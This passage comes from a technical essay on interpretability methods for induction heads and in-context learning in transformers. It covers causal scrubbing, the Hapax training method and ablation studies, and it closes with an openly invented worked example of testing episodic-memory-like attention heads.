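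More than one explanation can get a perfect score. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* tested the method on small programs whose workings were known, and the method often did well. For example, one program added four digits in a fixed order, and hypotheses about that order scored worse the more they got wrong. But another program compared 1/x with 1/y for digits from 1 to 9, and the hypothesis that it checked whether x was larger than y got a perfect score. The two rules always give the same answer but use different steps.

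When a list of 50 random tokens is followed by an exact copy, the token that came after the current token's first occurrence is always 49 positions back. A head that attends to that token because of the match therefore produces the same pattern as a head that always attends 49 positions back. Swapping between lists of this length can't distinguish the two heads, but varying the length would.

One of the method's developers replied to the post that more detailed hypotheses can distinguish such explanations. Scrubbing cannot identify the sorting method if the hypothesis is only that a component sorts a list, but if the hypothesis also specifies the intermediate steps, swapping their results can reveal that the model uses different ones. He also said he regretted presenting scrubbing as a test of hypotheses, and would rather describe it as a way to get a strong prediction from a hypothesis,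 which the researcher can compare with what happens.

Some explanations with the wrong input-output behaviour also pass, which is a worse problem. The swaps can improve predictions on some inputs and worsen them on others, leaving the average loss unchanged, as in the two-position table above. The post found this mainly when the original model made errors, which every language model does. Commenters suggested comparing the predictions text by text, or looking for the worst swap that a hypothesis allows. The developer objected that text-by-text comparisons also penalise an explanation for failing to reproduce random noise, which may not matter to someone who wants to explain average performance. This objection is partly valid here because in-context learning scores are averages, but a paper can easily report both measures.

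More recent work suggests that the problem is widespread. *ScrubID identifiability aware auditing for mechanistic interpretability* summarises a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues, who listed the possible explanations of simple logical functions and small networks and found that more than one could fit at several stages of the analysis. ScrubID looks for competing circuits in transformers and highlights the simplest one that reproduces the model's behaviour. The simplest circuit is a reasonable working hypothesis, but training does not guarantee that the model uses it.

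*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) builds function vectors from the heads whose outputs on a task differ most from their expected average. It selects these heads without patching or shuffled prompts. On one task, only two of its ten heads were also among the ten chosen by Todd and colleagues' method. If two largely different groups of heads can both supply a working vector, inserting one successfully doesn't show which group the model normally uses.

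The tests are still useful despite this objection. Scrubbing can reject a popular explanation, as it did when the simple account of induction recovered only 35%. To narrow the remaining candidates, a researcher should write down the strongest rival explanation in the same detail and find texts on which the two predict different results, such as lists of different lengths.

### Activations that the model never produces

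Swaps and insertions can put a model into states that never occur when it reads a text normally. Spoofing can then affect even the part of the head that the researcher meant to keep. Causal scrubbing takes every piece from a real run, but it may combine a query from one text with keys from another and values from a third, so the combination may be unrealistic.

The risk is fairly small for L10H7 because the score measures the head's direct effect on the logits, so no later head or perceptron has to process the filtered output. The risk is greater in the induction experiment, where the altered outputs of first-layer heads determine the attention of second-layer heads. Unfamiliar combinations could explain part of the simple hypothesis's poor result. The rise to 89% with more detailed hypotheses suggests that missing information caused much of the loss, though these hypotheses also make fewer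 swaps and so disturb the model less.

With function vectors, an unfamiliar state would explain a failure more easily than a success, because random disruption is unlikely to make a model give the right antonym. But a success could still be an artefact, since an unusually strong or early signal could activate a route that ordinary prompts don't use. A researcher can check whether the altered residual stream has a normal size and whether later heads attend where they would on a genuine prompt. They can also insert the output from one real prompt instead of an average, and put it back into the same heads instead of adding it all at one layer. If the effect appears only with the averaged sum at full strength, it is poor evidence about what those heads do when the model learns from examples.

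## Preventing the behaviour from forming in training

Ablating, blocking and filtering all act on a trained model, so the researcher has to choose which heads to change. Other heads may show the same behaviour or compensate for the change. Changing the training avoids this problem. If training doesn't reward copying from earlier text, copying should become rarer in every head, including those that researchers would not have identified from any score.

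Training a model that has few induction heads can also test whether other in-context abilities need these heads in order to develop. The timing that led Olsson and colleagues to their proposal about induction heads cannot establish this. Such training takes a lot of computing time. In the largest study of this kind so far, each model with one billion parameters took three days to train on eight graphics processors.

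### Taking away the reason to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*) first tried to suppress the attention pattern itself by adding a training-loss penalty when heads attended to the token after an earlier match. The pattern weakened, but the model still learned to copy random lists, because its heads attended one position further along and read the information there. They also tried resetting the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score passed 0.3. In a model with 160 million parameters, this produced about three times as many induction heads as ordinary training.

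They then changed what the model gains from copying. Their method is called Hapax, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. In ordinary training, every position counts towards the loss that the model's weights adjust to reduce. Hapax leaves some positions out:

the token at position t counts only if the pair (token t−1, token t) has not occurred earlier in the context

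In "the red cat saw the red dog", with each word as one token, the second "red" does not count because "the red" has already occurred, though the model still reads it. The second "the" counts because "saw the" is new, and "dog" counts because "red dog" is new.

Şahin and colleagues used this method to train a model with one billion parameters and 128 heads on 41.7 billion tokens. They trained a second model on the same data in the ordinary way. The rule excluded 31.7% of the tokens. A stricter version also treated tokens with similar initial vectors as the same, such as "National" with and without a space before it, and excluded 52.5%.

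In the copying test, the models received 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and had to predict the 25th. By the end of training, the model trained with Hapax had 66% lower accuracy than the ordinary model, and the one trained with the stricter version had 89% lower accuracy.

Hapax might copy badly simply because it trained on fewer positions. A third model, trained as a control, left out the same number of positions, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps it copied correctly 93.5% of the time, against 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for Hapax, so Hapax's poor copying was due almost entirely to which positions it left out. However, the control was trained only that far, about a quarter of the full run. Hapax seems to have regained some copying afterwards. Its accuracy was about a seventh of the ordinary model's at 5,000 steps, but the later figure of 66% below the ordinary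 model is about a third. The stricter version has no such control.

Hapax also penalises copying, as well as removing a reason to copy. In the example, a model that copies would predict "cat" after the second "red", but the correct token is "dog", and that position counts towards the loss. At every position that counts, the correct token is one that has not previously followed the current token. Hapax therefore rewards a model for avoiding the tokens that an induction head would promote. Masking random positions does not create this incentive.

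### Which in-context abilities survived

Şahin and colleagues separate extractive tasks, whose answer is somewhere in the prompt, from abstractive tasks, where the model must produce something new, such as a country's capital. Hapax did much worse than the ordinary model on extractive tasks. It picked the first of five words correctly 17.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the ordinary model, and found a person's name in a sentence 19.9% of the time, compared with 72.0%.

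For abstractive tasks they gave five examples per prompt. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples and a model can answer correctly by repeating it. They therefore ran each task again with prompts where the right answer to the final question never appeared among the examples.

| Kind of task | Number | Ordinary | Hapax | Ordinary, answer excluded | Hapax, answer excluded |
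|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter rules, such as capitalising | 8 | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Grammar and word meaning | 4 | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Facts | 11 | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translating single words | 8 | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying or answering questions about whole passages | 3 | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All | 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

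On average, the Hapax model did about as well as the ordinary one, and it did better with the answer excluded. Its accuracy was 78.2% on past tenses, against 55.3% for the ordinary model, and 42.3% on capital cities, against 29.6%. Both models improved on most tasks when they saw five examples instead of one, so they were using the examples. With the answer excluded, the two models also acquired these abilities at about the same time.

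The comparison with the answer excluded favours Hapax, though. Every label in such a prompt is wrong, so a model that copies labels will fail. On judging whether a text is positive or negative, the ordinary model fell from 64.6% to 2.7%. Hapax rose from 17.4% to 36.8%, probably because it had learned in training to avoid labels that had already appeared in the same place. Neither version of the test is neutral for tasks with few labels.

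Grammar, word meaning and translation tasks give a fairer comparison, because excluding the answer makes almost no difference there. Hapax was ahead on both kinds of task. Some of its lead may come from making fewer copying mistakes rather than learning the tasks better, but it clearly had not lost the ability to learn them. There is little evidence either way for tasks that both models could barely do, such as antonyms, where neither reached 3%.

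The stricter version averaged 10.9% on the abstractive tasks, or 12.8% with the answer excluded, though it beat the ordinary model on translation. We cannot tell whether its worse results on other tasks came from less copying or from less training, because it lost more than half of the training signal and there was no matching control.

A larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters each, gave similar results (25.2% for Hapax and 23.0% for ordinary training). These models are still small and were trained on far less text than commercial ones. Şahin and colleagues leave open whether abilities that need larger models or more complex reasoning would develop in the same way.

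### What happened to the induction heads

In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, most of them suddenly. In the Hapax model only one head did, and its score took 1,800 steps to rise. Two more pairs of models, with different random starting weights, had 8 and 9 such heads under ordinary training, and 1 and 2 under Hapax.

Some prefix matching survived, but six of the ten Hapax heads with the highest prefix-matching scores made the attended token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. Hapax training rewards avoiding repeats, which would produce such heads, because a head has to attend to the successor to suppress it. The method thus removes copying more thoroughly than it removes attention to the successor, so a claim about attention alone would need a different change to the training.

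Some of the remaining prefix matching may arise without being rewarded in training. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer with a strong previous-token head from the partly trained ordinary model and inserted it into a model with random weights. The highest prefix-matching score in the later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining pieces of a word, and once they exist, some later heads will match prefixes slightly by chance.

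Function vector heads still formed under Hapax, and removing them hurt performance on abstractive tasks more than removing the heads with high prefix-matching scores did. Many function vector heads begin as induction heads in ordinary training, but they seem able to form without a stage of strong induction.

The study also shows that the usual token-loss difference depends mostly on repetition. The difference jumped early in the ordinary model's training, as usual, but in the Hapax model it stayed near zero and then became negative, even while few-shot accuracy was improving. When Şahin and colleagues counted only texts in which copying would not have given the right token at position 50 or 500, the jump in the ordinary model disappeared and the two models no longer differed measurably. Recalculating the difference on only those kinds of texts would show whether the CMR-like heads that Ji-An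 and colleagues removed do anything besides help with repeats.

### More induction without better learning

The opposite experiment encourages induction and checks whether in-context learning improves. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short artificial passages into the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Each passage had 20 random tokens, a separator, and then the same 20 tokens again. They compared four kinds of training:

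- natural text only
- natural text with forward copies, which exercise induction
- natural text with backward copies, in which the second half is reversed
- natural text with a random mixture of forward and backward copies

At the start, a passage came before half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. All models of the same size trained for the same number of steps on sequences of the same length, so no kind of training used more computation than another.

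On 14 standard benchmarks, the best model with artificial copies always scored within 0.3 percentage points of the natural-text model of the same size. On 19 simple few-shot tasks, results were similar at the two smaller sizes, but the natural-text model was clearly better at one billion parameters. Backward copies did not produce heads that copy backwards; the highest score for such a head at any size was about 0.04.

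Sabry and Belz conclude that producing a mechanism does not make it load-bearing. A head is load-bearing if the model does worse without it. A head with a very high induction score may not be load-bearing, because the score does not measure whether the rest of the model relies on the head.

To find out which heads few-shot performance depended on, the researchers removed the top 2% of heads by induction score in each layer, and compared this with removing the same number of random heads. The table gives the change in average few-shot score as a percentage of the intact model's score, first for removing the induction heads and then for removing the random heads.

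| Kind of training | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text | −22.6 / +17.0 | −14.6 / −4.2 | −19.5 / −4.0 |
| Forward copies | −4.9 / +7.3 | −10.3 / +3.8 | −14.5 / −2.6 |
| Backward copies | −5.3 / +5.3 | −8.3 / −1.2 | −12.9 / +0.7 |
| Mixture | −19.2 / 0.0 | −12.5 / 0.0 | −8.7 / −4.0 |

Removing induction heads hurt performance more than removing random heads in all 12 models, and the drop was largest in the natural-text model at every size. Sabry and Belz suggest that training on natural text makes a model rely on a few heads, while early training on copying leaves more heads that can replace each other.

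The evidence for this difference between kinds of training is weaker than it appears from the first number in each cell. At 0.5 billion parameters, the gap between removing induction heads and removing random heads is 10.4 points for natural text, 14.1 for forward copies and 12.5 for the mixture, which reverses the order. At 0.13 billion, removing random heads improved the natural-text model's score by 17%, so chance differences must be large.

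"Top 2%" is also a poor description of the removed heads. The models have 12, 16 or 24 heads per layer, so 2% of a layer is less than half a head. The paper rounds this up to one head per layer when measuring induction scores. If the ablation followed the same rule, it removed 12 of 144 heads (8%) in the smallest model and 30 of 720 (4%) in the largest. In the smallest natural-text model, only three of those 12 heads had a positive induction score, so much of the damage could have come from removing heads that do no induction.

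The largest models also give little evidence that induction can strengthen without improving learning. At that size, 12 of the selected heads in the natural-text model had positive induction scores, compared with six in the model trained on forward copies, and the natural-text model was also the better few-shot learner. The conclusion therefore rests mainly on the two smaller sizes, where artificial copies produced induction heads in earlier layers and in slightly larger numbers without a clear gain in learning. Because the artificial passages replaced natural text, the models trained on them predicted ordinary text worse at every size, which could have cancelled out a small benefit.

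### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

An earlier paper, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024), studied how induction heads form in small transformers with two layers of attention heads and no perceptrons. Each prompt showed two handwritten characters with arbitrary labels and then one of the characters again, as in "A 0 B 1 A", and the model had to give its label. For a long time, accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing between the two labels. Then the loss dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

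To find out what this drop depends on, Singh and colleagues kept some parts of the circuit fixed in working order from the first training step, so the model had to learn only the rest. They call this clamping.

| Parts supplied | What the model still has to learn | How the loss falls |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
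| The whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | The previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 steps |
| The previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smoothly |
| The previous-token head and copying | Matching | Almost smoothly |

They conclude that three parts have to form together: the previous-token head, the match between query and key, and the copying of the label. The model learns each one quickly if the other two already work. Suppose the circuit's output is the product of three strengths, a × b × c, and each starts at 0.1. Raising a to 0.2 raises the product from 0.001 to 0.002, which hardly changes the loss. If b and c are already 1, the same step raises the product from 0.1 to 0.2, an increase a hundred times as large. Training therefore progresses slowly until all three strengths have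 grown a little, and then all three improve together.

Matching took longer to learn when the data had more kinds of character, and copying took longer when it had more labels. Either change delays the sudden drop, so a delay alone does not show which part was slow to learn.

Clamping can also show that a model doesn't need a component during training. The second layer had eight heads, and several of them became strong induction heads. When Singh and colleagues switched off all but one of the eight from the start of training, the model still learned the task, but later, whichever head they kept. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a related result in an even simpler model, described by 19 numbers. Three of them make up the induction head, which formed as well, or slightly faster, without the other 16.

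These models learned one artificial task that can only be solved by looking up a label. A language model may have other ways of getting the right answer from the start.

### Needed for development or needed in use

A behaviour is developmentally necessary for an ability if models trained without the behaviour do not acquire the ability. It is operationally necessary if a finished model loses the ability when a researcher removes only the behaviour. A behaviour can be necessary in one sense but not the other. For example, scaffolding is needed to build an arch but not to keep it up, while a house may need a load-bearing wall to stay up even though the builder could have used columns instead.

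| | Removing the behaviour from an ordinary model destroys the ability | Removing it does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| The ability does not develop without the behaviour | Necessary in both senses | Necessary only during training |
| The ability develops without the behaviour | The ordinary model relies on it, but there is another route | Necessary in neither sense |

In the Hapax experiment, some abstractive abilities developed in a model with much less copying and no sudden rise of induction heads. These abilities therefore don't need the usual amount of copying or a sudden rise of induction heads to develop. The model still did some copying and matching, so the result does not show that the abilities would develop with no induction at all.

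It also does not show which column an ordinary model belongs in. A retrained model has different weights throughout and may do the same task in a different way, as happened when the penalised model learned to copy from the neighbouring position. Removing the two strongest previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero, while the Hapax models lost accuracy more gradually. Previous-token heads do more than support induction, so the ordinary model does not necessarily depend on copying. But it does depend on particular heads in a way that the retrained models do not, and measuring only the retrained models would not have revealed this.

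Even within one ordinary model, the heads that matter early in training may not be those that matter at the end. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three language models, two with about one billion parameters and one that uses about one billion of its seven billion at a time. Of all the heads that were induction heads either when the circuit first formed or at the end of training, only about a third were induction heads at both points. If each group had ten heads, about five would be in both. Some of the early heads came to attend mostly to the first token, and removing them no longer did harm. Others became duplicate-token heads, which the model still needed for copying although they no longer scored as induction heads. Ablating the final model's induction heads therefore tests a partly different group from the one whose appearance coincided with the jump in token-loss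 difference.

If an ability had failed to develop under Hapax, that alone would not have shown that the ability depends on the behaviour. The change might have removed another useful training signal, as the stricter version probably did, or the ability might only have needed more time, as in the clamped models with a single head. To test these explanations, a researcher would have to train for longer and, as a control, mask the same number of positions unrelated to the behaviour.

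A researcher could study the two kinds of necessity together by changing the training partway through. They could take several checkpoints of an ordinary model, continue training each one once with Hapax and once with random masking, and track copying and abstractive accuracy separately. If abstractive accuracy fell as soon as copying did and then recovered, the ordinary model had probably been relying on copying and had to learn another way to do the abstractive tasks. If abstractive accuracy never fell, the model had probably already stopped relying on copying, or never had.

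## A worked test of the episodic-memory claim

Ji-An and colleagues could not say whether the human-like shape of a head's attention helps a model learn from context or merely accompanies something else that does. A limited literature search found no later study that edits this shape and then measures in-context learning. Bajaj and colleagues remove whole heads instead, as does *Beyond Semantics*.

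The closest study is *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, by Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026). They gave two Llama 3.1 models a full-length detective novel and asked which of two 50-word passages had come first. In each model, one head retrieves a signal that tracks a passage's position in the book, along a single direction in the head's output. Removing that direction while the model reread the two passages lowered accuracy by 10 to 15%, to near chance. Making the signal 1.75 times as strong in the smaller model raised accuracy by up to 9%. This is good evidence that a model can retrieve roughly when something occurred, which is a central idea of CMR. But the edit changes the head's output, not how its attention spreads around a match, and judging the order of passages is a much narrower ability than in-context learning.

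This experiment targets the spread of attention in Mistral-7B, an open model with 1,024 heads. The design is illustrative and all its results are invented. Ji-An and colleagues measured CMR distances in this model but did not ablate its heads, so a researcher would first have to confirm that removing the CMR-like heads makes in-context learning worse.

### Step 1: state the claim as a change to the attention pattern

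Testing the claim that these heads work like episodic memory requires a version that specifies what to change. One version is that when the current token has occurred before, attention to the neighbours of that earlier occurrence lowers the loss late in a web page. The neighbours are the nine tokens at lags −5 to −1 and +2 to +5. Lags 0 and +1 are excluded because duplicate-token heads and induction heads attend there without any contiguity.

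Lags are easy to define on a shuffled list that repeats once. On a web page, a token may have no earlier occurrence or dozens of them, so the researcher needs some rules:

- **No earlier occurrence.** Leave the head's attention unchanged at that position.
- **Several occurrences.** Label the tokens around all of them. In "the cat and the dog", "cat" comes right after the first "the" and two places before the second, so it is both a successor and a neighbour. It counts as a successor.
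- **Recent tokens.** Label only tokens at least 65 places back, because heads attend to recent text for many other reasons.
- **Words of several tokens.** Label the rest of the successor's word separately.
- **Partial matches.** Mark neighbours whose own preceding tokens partly match the current ones, so that the analysis can be repeated without them.

Attention heads often use an earlier occurrence of a token other than the latest one, though always choosing the latest would be simpler. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, studied 16 heads in Mistral-7B that copy from earlier occurrences in novels. A rule that picked the occurrence with the longest matching run of preceding tokens chose the same one as the heads only about half the time.

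The 65-token limit also comes from Oskin's measurements. Heads put about 60% of their attention on sinks, which are tokens, such as the first one, that absorb attention when a head has little to add. About half of the rest goes to the current token and the 64 before it. The limit also helps because no edit can affect the loss at token 50, so any change in the token-loss difference must come from token 500.

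Words of several tokens matter because a second kind of induction head copies whole words and attends to a word's last token, as Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. Llama 2 splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When a phrase containing "the windowpane" is repeated, these heads attend from the second "the" back to the first "ane", which is three tokens after the first "the" (lag +3). This attention pattern looks like contiguity, but the head is copying the next word.

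Partial matches can also put weight on tokens next to the best match. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows that an induction circuit can weight earlier positions by how much of the preceding text matches, even if the matching tokens are not consecutive. Suppose a text contains "very very good idea" and later reaches "very very" again. "Good" is the best match, but "idea" also gets some weight because the word two places before it is "very".

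### Step 2: pair the heads

The researcher looks for pairs of heads in the same layer with nearly equal induction scores, copying scores and function vector scores. In each pair, one head has a CMR distance below 0.2 and the other has a distance above 0.6. This gap avoids borderline cases around the 0.5 threshold that Ji-An and colleagues used.

The CMR-like heads must also attend to neighbours on web pages, not just on shuffled words. Oskin found that, averaged over all the heads in Mistral-7B, 1.7% of the attention outside sinks went to the token after the latest occurrence, 1.5% to an earlier occurrence and 1.0% to the token before it. Individual heads can be far above these averages. A researcher could reasonably require each CMR-like head to give the labelled neighbours at least 10% of its attention where there is a match, and measure this on pages that they will not use again.

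Suitable pairs may be scarce. A head with an induction score of 0.95 has at most 5% of its attention left for neighbours on the test list, and most heads with high induction scores are CMR-like. The pairs will therefore probably have moderate induction scores. If, say, 12 pairs qualify, the researcher ablates the 12 CMR-like heads together, then their 12 partners, and compares the damage.

### Steps 3 to 6: edit the CMR-like heads

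**Step 3** moves the neighbours' weight to the successor. A head that put 30% of its attention on the successor and 15% on the neighbours now puts 45% on the successor. The extra weight on the successor could make up for the missing neighbours, so the researcher repeats the edit but moves the weight to the first token instead. Recent tokens would be a poor choice because, in the two layers where Oskin tested it, spreading a head's sink attention over the last 64 tokens did more damage than switching the head off.

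**Step 4** swaps the weights at lags +2 and −2, +3 and −3, and so on up to +5 and −5, leaving the weights on the successor and lag −1 unchanged. This reverses most of the forward asymmetry without changing the total attention to the neighbours.

**Step 5** imposes the CMR curve that best fits the head's scores on shuffled words. If c(k) is the fitted score at lag k and W is the head's total weight on the 11 lags around an occurrence, then:

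new weight at lag k = W × e^c(k) / Σ e^c(m), summed over m = −5 to +5

For example, suppose W is 40% and the fitted scores are 3 at the successor, 2 at lag +2, 1 at lags −1 and 0, and 0 elsewhere. The successor gets 20% and the nine neighbours together get 17%. The rest of the head's attention at that position goes to the first token, and the output-value part is unchanged. A second run keeps the successor's 20% but moves the neighbours' 17% to the first token as well. If the full curve does no better than this successor-only version, the human-like part of the curve adds nothing.

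Imposing attention patterns has a precedent. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) replaced heads' attention with a uniform pattern and, separately, with their average pattern on the test set. Both replacements gave the same result.

**Step 6** keeps the head's own attention pattern but replaces the content it takes from the neighbours with content from tokens at the same lags in another text. A separate run replaces only the successor's content. The replacement is limited to these positions because replacing the content at every position would amount to ablating the whole head.

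This step can also test Ji-An and colleagues' suggestion that neighbours help when retrieval of the next token is unreliable. If they are right, losing the neighbours should do more harm when the successor's content has already been replaced.

Every edit needs controls. For steps 3, 4 and 6, the researcher makes 200 random versions that change the same amount of attention or content in the same heads, but at distant tokens outside the labelled neighbourhoods. If those tokens have too little weight for a change of that size, the original edit and its control must both be made smaller. For step 5, the controls move the neighbours' share of the curve to random distant tokens. For step 2, the researcher randomly chooses which head in each pair to call CMR-like.

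### What each explanation predicts

"Rises" in the table means that the loss at token 500 goes up by more than it does in the controls.

| Explanation | 2. Ablate each group | 3. Move neighbours' weight | 4. Swap directions | 5. Full CMR curve against successor only | 6. Replace content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like contiguity | CMR-like heads matter more | Rises, at least when the weight goes to the first token | Rises | Full curve is better | Rises for neighbours |
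| Exact successor matching | Little difference | No rise | No rise | No difference | Rises for the successor only |
| Copying whole words | Either group may matter more | Rises if the next word has several tokens | Rises for the same words | Full curve is better for the same words | Rises for the rest of the word |
| Other content written from the successor | Either group may matter more | No rise | No rise | No difference | Rises for the successor only |
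| Function-vector activity | Little difference | No rise | No rise | Both do badly | Little or no rise |
| Support for later heads | Either group may matter more | Rises only if later heads use the neighbours | Rises only if they use the direction | Depends on what they use | Rises for whatever they use |
| General importance | Either group may matter more | No rise | No rise | Both do badly | No rise |
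| Other behaviour on natural text | Either group may matter more | No rise | No rise | Both do badly | Little or no rise |

Contiguity and whole-word copying predict almost the same results, so the test must label the rest of the successor's word separately. The test does not distinguish well between successor matching and other uses of the successor's content, but neither requires the neighbours. Support for later heads is compatible with the claim in step 1 if those heads use the neighbours' content. Repeating the edit with later attention patterns frozen would help to check this.

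### An invented set of results

Before running the edits, the researcher chooses the loss at token 500, averaged over 10,000 new web pages, as the main outcome. Correcting for the eight planned tests gives a significance threshold of 0.00625, so an effect counts as significant only if it is larger than in all 200 controls.

Ablating the 12 CMR-like heads raises the loss at token 500 by 0.080 nats and hardly changes it at token 50. Ablating their partners raises the loss at token 500 by 0.074 nats. The researcher decided in advance to treat any difference below 0.008 nats, a tenth of the first increase, as too small to matter.

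The intervals in the table show the uncertainty from the choice of pages. The researcher calculates them by repeatedly resampling the pages, as Huang resampled the test prompts 2,000 times. The effect is the rise in loss for every edit except step 5, where it is the advantage of the full CMR curve over the successor-only version.

| Test | Effect in nats | 95% interval | Lowest and highest control | Above all controls? |
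|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. CMR-like heads minus partners | 0.006 | −0.003 to 0.015 | −0.024 to 0.025 | No |
| 3. Neighbours' weight to the successor | −0.002 | −0.005 to 0.001 | −0.006 to 0.004 | No |
| 3. Neighbours' weight to the first token | 0.019 | 0.015 to 0.023 | 0.001 to 0.009 | Yes |
| 4. Forward and backward neighbours swapped | 0.012 | 0.009 to 0.015 | −0.003 to 0.005 | Yes |
| 5. Advantage of the full CMR curve | 0.015 | 0.011 to 0.019 | −0.010 to 0.002 | Yes |
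| 6. Neighbours' content replaced | 0.021 | 0.016 to 0.026 | 0.002 to 0.011 | Yes |
| 3. Only the rest of the successor's word, to the first token | 0.016 | 0.013 to 0.019 | 0.000 to 0.007 | Yes |
| 3. Only the other neighbours, to the first token | 0.002 | −0.001 to 0.005 | 0.000 to 0.007 | No |

Moving the neighbours' weight to the first token raises the loss by 0.019 nats, almost a quarter of the increase from ablating the heads, so the neighbours are useful. A researcher who had only tested moving the weight to the successor would have missed this, because the stronger successor must have made up for the missing neighbours. The results for swapping directions, imposing the CMR curve and replacing the content also fit human-like contiguity.

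The last two rows change the conclusion by showing that nearly all of the benefit comes from the rest of the successor's word. The other neighbours contribute about 0.002 nats, and the top of their interval, 0.005, is below 0.008, the smallest effect the researcher considered important. The comparison of ablated groups adds little, because its interval includes both no difference and one large enough to matter.

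These heads' attention to neighbours improves prediction on web pages, mainly by helping the model copy words that span several tokens. The results do not support the claim that episodic-memory-like retrieval in these heads drives in-context learning.

If the other neighbours had contributed 0.015 nats, and the effect had remained after excluding partial matches, the results would have supported a role for contiguity. "Drives" would still have been too strong a word, because contiguity would have accounted for less than a fifth of the heads' effect.

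### Results that would leave the claim undecided

Some outcomes would not justify a verdict either way:

- The interval for the other neighbours runs from −0.004 to 0.012, so it includes both zero and an effect large enough to matter.
- Moving the neighbours' weight raises the loss, but some control edits raise it just as much.
- Replacing the neighbours' content does harm, but moving their weight to the first token does not. The wrong content may then be misleading the model.
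- The effect appears only when the researcher labels the latest occurrence and disappears when all occurrences are included.
- The neighbours' contribution disappears when the researcher excludes partial matches, but so few neighbours remain that the interval is very wide.

If no CMR-like head gives neighbours a meaningful share of its attention on web pages, the claim fails for those heads on that kind of text. A shortage of suitable partners rules out only the comparison in step 2.

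Results from web pages also would not show what happens in few-shot prompts, many of which are too short for the 65-token limit. To test those prompts, a researcher would need a shorter limit and separate controls.

### Questions for judging an ablation paper

Huang ranks causal claims from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability (a researcher can read the information from the head), an intervention effect, a specific causal contribution and a mechanistic role. Removing heads and finding more damage than in random controls supports an intervention effect. These questions help to check whether a paper has enough evidence for a stronger claim:

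- Which behaviour does the paper say is responsible, and could someone remove it without removing the head?
- Do the heads show that behaviour on the texts used to measure the damage?
- Did the researchers choose the heads on one set of texts and test them on another?
- Did they check that the code changes only the intended heads?
- How many random groups did they use, and did these match the selected heads by layer and on the strongest rival property?
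- Could the outcome get worse for reasons unrelated to in-context learning, or was it already too close to its minimum or maximum to show a change?
- Does the result hold with a different replacement for the removed output or attention?
- If they edited the behaviour itself, did equally large edits elsewhere in the same heads do less harm?
- What result would have counted against their explanation, and did they decide this before seeing the data?
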